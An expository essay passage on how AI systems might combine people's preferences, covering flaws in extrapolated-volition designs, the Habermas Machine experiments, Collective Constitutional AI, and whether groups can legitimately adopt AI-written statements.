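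Another method rescales each person's ratings to have the same variance, then adds them up. This can give one person far more influence than others, even though it seems to weight everyone equally. Suppose there are *N* possible futures, and Bob rates one of them 1 and all the others 0. His ratings have a standard deviation of about 1/√*N*, so rescaling multiplies them by about √*N*. Someone who rates half the futures 1 and half 0 has a standard deviation of 1/2, so rescaling only doubles her ratings. Bob therefore outweighs about √*N*/2 people like her. With 10²² possible futures, he outweighs about 50 billion, so he gets his way even if everyone else gives his favorite future the lowest rating.

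A later version of Yudkowsky's proposal gives each person a delegate. The delegates negotiate on the assumption that if they can't agree, a lottery will decide whose choice prevails. This protects small minorities, but it also rewards threats. Suppose one delegate in a hundred wants everyone else to suffer. The others face a 1 percent chance of that future, so each should be willing to accept a loss of up to 1 percent of the threatened harm to avoid it. If the delegate wanted to do ten times as much harm, he could demand ten times as much.

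The designers could respond by letting delegates propose only changes that leave nobody worse off. According to *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, delegates would then have nothing to vote on, because among billions of people every possible action, including inaction, makes things worse for someone. This is slightly overstated, since inaction harms nobody by definition if we compare each future with what would happen without the AI. But inaction may be the only option left, because some people would count any improvement in the lives of those they hate as a loss.

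The essay concludes that the whole idea of an AI that does what a group wants is flawed. Steve, an ordinary person, should care most about what a powerful AI wants for him, and in all these designs the group decides that. The AI could ignore other people's wishes about Steve unless they express concern for his well-being or he would approve of the AI considering them. This would protect him from people who want to hurt him, but someone must still decide which wishes are about Steve. For example, if he plays the drums at night and his neighbor wants to sleep, the neighbor's wish is about both of them.

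Yudkowsky replies that fixed protections for individuals would also be a choice programmers make for everybody. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult, for example, so an AI that followed only the baby's own extrapolated wishes might turn it into something its parents wouldn't recognize as human. He adds that a collective procedure can later decide to give individuals control over their own lives, but a procedure that starts with individual control can't later return to collective decisions. This is a good reason to be cautious about fixed rules, but a collective procedure can also become irreversible, because a majority that had disenfranchised everyone else wouldn't restore their say.

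In a mailing list post, Yudkowsky also denied that the collective volition is something external that the AI tries to satisfy. He thought that starting the AI would be an approximate act of humanity's will. That helps only if people would accept the method of combining their wishes, which the objection disputes. The Last Judge is a more practical answer, although it leaves one person to accept or reject the future on behalf of billions.

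### The Habermas Machine

Nobody can yet extrapolate humanity's wishes, but researchers have built systems that look for agreement among people as they are. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe one from Google DeepMind. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Groups of about five people in the United Kingdom considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They worked separately, in these steps:

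1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule uses these predictions to select the most promising ones.
4. The members rank the selected drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
5. Each member criticizes the winner. The system writes revised statements, and the members rank those.
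6. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. In three sets of experiments, members preferred the revised statement 64 to 68 percent of the time. In another experiment, members also preferred revisions based on their criticisms to revisions that ignored them, which showed that they didn't prefer the revised statement just because it came later.

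The experiments involved 5,734 people. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. They trained the mediators and paid them a bonus for statements that the group liked best. Members preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The comparison had no criticism stage, so it tested only first drafts. The mediators weren't professionals, but the system used Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and a current model could probably write better drafts. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but detected no difference in how fairly they summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

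Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of members on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger. A group that splits four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. After using the system, groups scored about 8 points higher on average. One person joining the larger side in a group of five raises the score by 40, so the average gain is equivalent to one person switching in one of every five groups. Groups that only read one another's opinions didn't move closer together. Groups also converged when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so having a good mediator may matter more than having an AI one.

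To measure how much weight the statements gave to minorities, the researchers used a program that places texts on a scale between the two sides of an issue. If the majority's opinions average 1 and the minority's average 0, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. The first statements gave minorities an average weight of 0.29, which matched their average share of members. In the revised statements, their weight rose to 0.36. This is a rough measure, since a text's place on the scale explained only 41 percent of the variation in people's stated positions.

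The members' own opinions tended to move toward the majority. The majority side grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions and the minority side in 20 to 26 percent. People in the minority may have found it easier to give way once the statement acknowledged their objections, although the experiments didn't test this.

Later, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42 to 57 percent. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. The system can help people reconsider some questions, but it may produce little new agreement on those where their views are most entrenched.

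A popular statement may offer a compromise or describe the disagreement well without expressing a shared view of the policy. Tessler and colleagues accept this, and suggest that people may endorse a statement because they think it came from a fair process. So a council deciding whether to lower the voting age can't treat endorsement of the statement as support for the change.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

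The AI company Anthropic trains its models partly with a *constitution*, a list of principles that an AI uses to judge which of two answers is better. As of 2023, the company's employees had written the constitution for its model, Claude. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt by Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project to have the public write one.

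They recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. To avoid irrelevant answers, they invited only people who had read about and discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on those of others. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 38 votes each. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that the training couldn't satisfy, which left 275 statements.

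Polis sorted the participants into two clusters by their voting patterns. Huang and colleagues then scored each statement *s* by multiplying the estimated chance that a member of each cluster would agree with it:

score(s) = P(agree | cluster A) × P(agree | cluster B).

If 86 percent of each cluster agrees with a statement, its score is 0.74. If everyone in one cluster agrees but only 72 percent of the other does, average support is still 86 percent for clusters of equal size, but the score falls to 0.72. The researchers kept statements scoring above 0.723, so they would keep the first statement and narrowly reject the second.

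The formula's result also depends on how many clusters the program finds. With three clusters instead of two, 86 percent support in each would give only 0.64, well below the cutoff. The researchers set the cutoff by going down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the company's own constitution, so that they could compare the two. They did not base it on how much agreement a public principle should have.

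In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out a flaw in methods that reward agreement across groups. Suppose 80 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans support one statement, while 30 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans support another. If the parties are the same size, the first statement has 45 percent support overall and the second has 32.5 percent. Yet the second counts as the better bridge, and the product formula also ranks it higher, by 0.105 to 0.08. A high cutoff would exclude both statements, so the problem is much worse when a system must choose a winner than when it can leave a question unanswered.

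The public constitution left several questions unanswered. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's announcement of the project, lists two statements that failed for lack of agreement between the clusters. One put the common good ahead of individual rights, and the other put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The organizers had written both as examples to get participants started. Other statements, such as one proposing that AI should be an ordained minister, failed because few people supported them.

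Anthropic (2023) counts 75 principles in the public constitution, and about half of its ideas overlap with those in the company's version. The public constitution puts more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one on each constitution. The models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, and raters found them similarly helpful. The model with the public constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine areas of a test for social bias. Raters judged the model with the company's constitution slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 percent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference barely statistically significant, whereas Anthropic reported no significant difference.

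When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the model with the public constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. But on political questions, the public constitution's model matched Americans' opinions less closely than the other, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it declined to take a side more often. Training a model on principles that Americans share thus made it less like Americans on the subjects that divide them, which is sensible for an assistant but would be a failure in a simulated voter.

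### Systems since then

One alternative is to publish several statements instead of one. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes a system that does this, Generative Social Choice, which was first released in 2023. A newer version followed in 2025. A language model drafts a statement for part of the group, and the system sets aside the people predicted to like it most, then repeats the process with those who remain. With 100 people and five statements, each statement covers 20 people, and the method is designed so that no 20 people who share a strong view go unrepresented. In a test on abortion policy, 84 percent of participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view excellently or exceptionally.

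This preserves disagreements that a common core would leave out, but it doesn't settle which abortion law a legislature should pass. Revel and Pénigaud add that participants liked statements from a simply prompted language model roughly as much as those from the more elaborate method. That method's main advantage may therefore be its guarantee to minorities.

Other recent projects use AI for different parts of the process. Lazar and Manuali mention work by Jarrett and colleagues (2025), who trained language models to stand in for individual people in collective decisions. If those people never see the result, they lose the ability to reject a draft, which is the most valuable feature of the Habermas Machine. Revel and Pénigaud report that James Fishkin's team, which runs deliberative polls, has also been trying to use AI to extend such discussions to more of the public.

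Governments have an immediate use for AI summaries because they receive more public comments than their staff can read. Beth Simone Noveck writes in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026) that AI can increasingly do in hours the sorting and summarizing that once took teams days or weeks. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* points out that good evidence on how well AI supports public deliberation has been scarcer than demonstrations of AI doing so.

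### Agreement that is empty, vague or accidental

A group can lack a common core simply because it is large. If 80 percent of a population hold some view, there is about a one-in-three chance that five people picked at random all hold it. For 50 people, the chance is about one in 70,000. The Habermas Machine's small groups therefore had a far easier task than a nation would. In one set of experiments, 23 percent of groups were already on the same side before they began. A large group can have a common core only if it includes views that nearly all members share, and then somebody has to choose a cutoff.

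A summary can also win wide agreement by being vague. The public constitution has separate principles for choosing the answer that "has the most good qualities", the one that is "as smart as possible" and the one that is "least scary". These are hard to object to, but they give little guidance when a user asks for frank medical advice that is both helpful and frightening. The AI that compares answers during training must then decide what counts as a good quality, so it supplies much of the meaning of the words the public agreed on.

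The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin described a less obvious problem called *spurious unanimity*. People can agree on a policy only because they hold opposite beliefs about what it will do and want opposite outcomes. Suppose Nadia rents a flat and Leo wants to buy one. Both support a rent cap. Nadia is 90 percent sure that landlords will keep letting their flats, which would allow her to stay in hers cheaply. Leo is 90 percent sure that landlords will sell, which would give him more flats to choose from. If landlords don't sell, he expects tenants to stay and fewer flats to come up for sale than before.

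| | Chance that landlords keep letting | Value if they keep letting | Value if they sell | Expected value of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 90% | +10 | −15 | +7.5 |
| Leo | 10% | −15 | +10 | +7.5 |

Nadia's expected value from the cap is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15, or 7.5, and Leo's is the same with the outcomes reversed. Having no cap is worth 0 to each of them, so both favor the cap, and the unanimity condition requires the group to support it. But if they discussed the evidence and both settled on a 50 percent chance, each would expect 5 − 7.5, or −2.5, and both would oppose the cap. If their numbers are comparable, the cap also does more harm than good whatever landlords do, since one person gains 10 and the other loses 15.

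Agreement for different reasons isn't always a problem. If Nadia wanted the cap to protect tenants, Leo wanted it to keep artists in the city, and the cap would do both, they would still support it after discussing the facts. Unanimity is spurious when it depends on conflicting factual beliefs, because at least one person must be badly wrong about what will happen. This is why Harsanyi's argument for adding up preferences assumes that people agree about how likely events are.

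Polis records votes without reasons, so it would count Nadia and Leo as agreeing. The Habermas Machine collects their reasons and could reveal the conflict, but it is trained to write statements that people endorse, and both might endorse "We support a rent cap because it will make housing easier to find." Extrapolated volition handles this better, at least in principle, because if both knew what landlords would do, one of them would stop supporting the cap. Extrapolation can therefore remove agreements from the common core as well as add them.

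### Can a group adopt what an AI writes for it?

Revel and Pénigaud doubt that any AI system can discover what a people wants. Like Riker, they think a collective will has no definite content apart from a procedure, and they add that people's preferences depend partly on how the question is asked. They would use AI summaries to get a sense of direction, but not to make binding decisions.

They give several reasons for this limit. Everyone can see that a vote counts each person once, but nobody can easily check whether a language model gave equal weight to a thousand opinions. Citizens can hold an elected official responsible for a decision, but they can't hold a model responsible, even if it produces plausible justifications. People might also defer to a system because it seems cleverer than they are. Finally, members of a citizens' assembly meet, form bonds and take joint responsibility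 for their proposals, but people who type opinions into a computer separately don't become a group that can act. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

The best defense of these systems is that members can approve or reject what the AI writes. Revel and Pénigaud largely accept this as a test of a summary's legitimacy, since they think people give a summary authority by recognizing it as their own. The Habermas Machine partly meets the test, because members rank the statements and criticize the winner. The rankings also weaken the complaint that nobody can inspect the process, since anyone can check the count even if the drafting remains obscure.

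Control over drafting still matters, as control over the order of votes did in the House in 1956. If the system shows members four drafts, they can't choose a fifth they would have preferred. Members would have more control if they could submit their own drafts or vote for no group statement. They also have to approve the final text. The Americans who used Polis voted on separate statements, which researchers then selected, merged and reworded. The process didn't end with a vote on the finished constitution.

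Lazar and Manuali would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions and use them to strengthen public debate instead. That seems right for a system that replaces people's votes, but too strict for one that only proposes a text. Committees often adopt reports written by their staff, and a report becomes the committee's own when the members vote for it under their rules. An AI could do the staff's work if members had time to read the draft, amend it and attach a dissent. Noveck similarly asks that summaries of public comments preserve disagreements, that readers be able to trace each claim to the original comments, and that commenters be able to challenge the result.

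An unorganized group can't adopt a draft in this way. Suppose a city showed an AI-written statement on rent caps to 200 randomly chosen young renters and 180 approved it. That would be good evidence that most of the city's young renters would accept it too, but the renters who never saw it would not have approved it.
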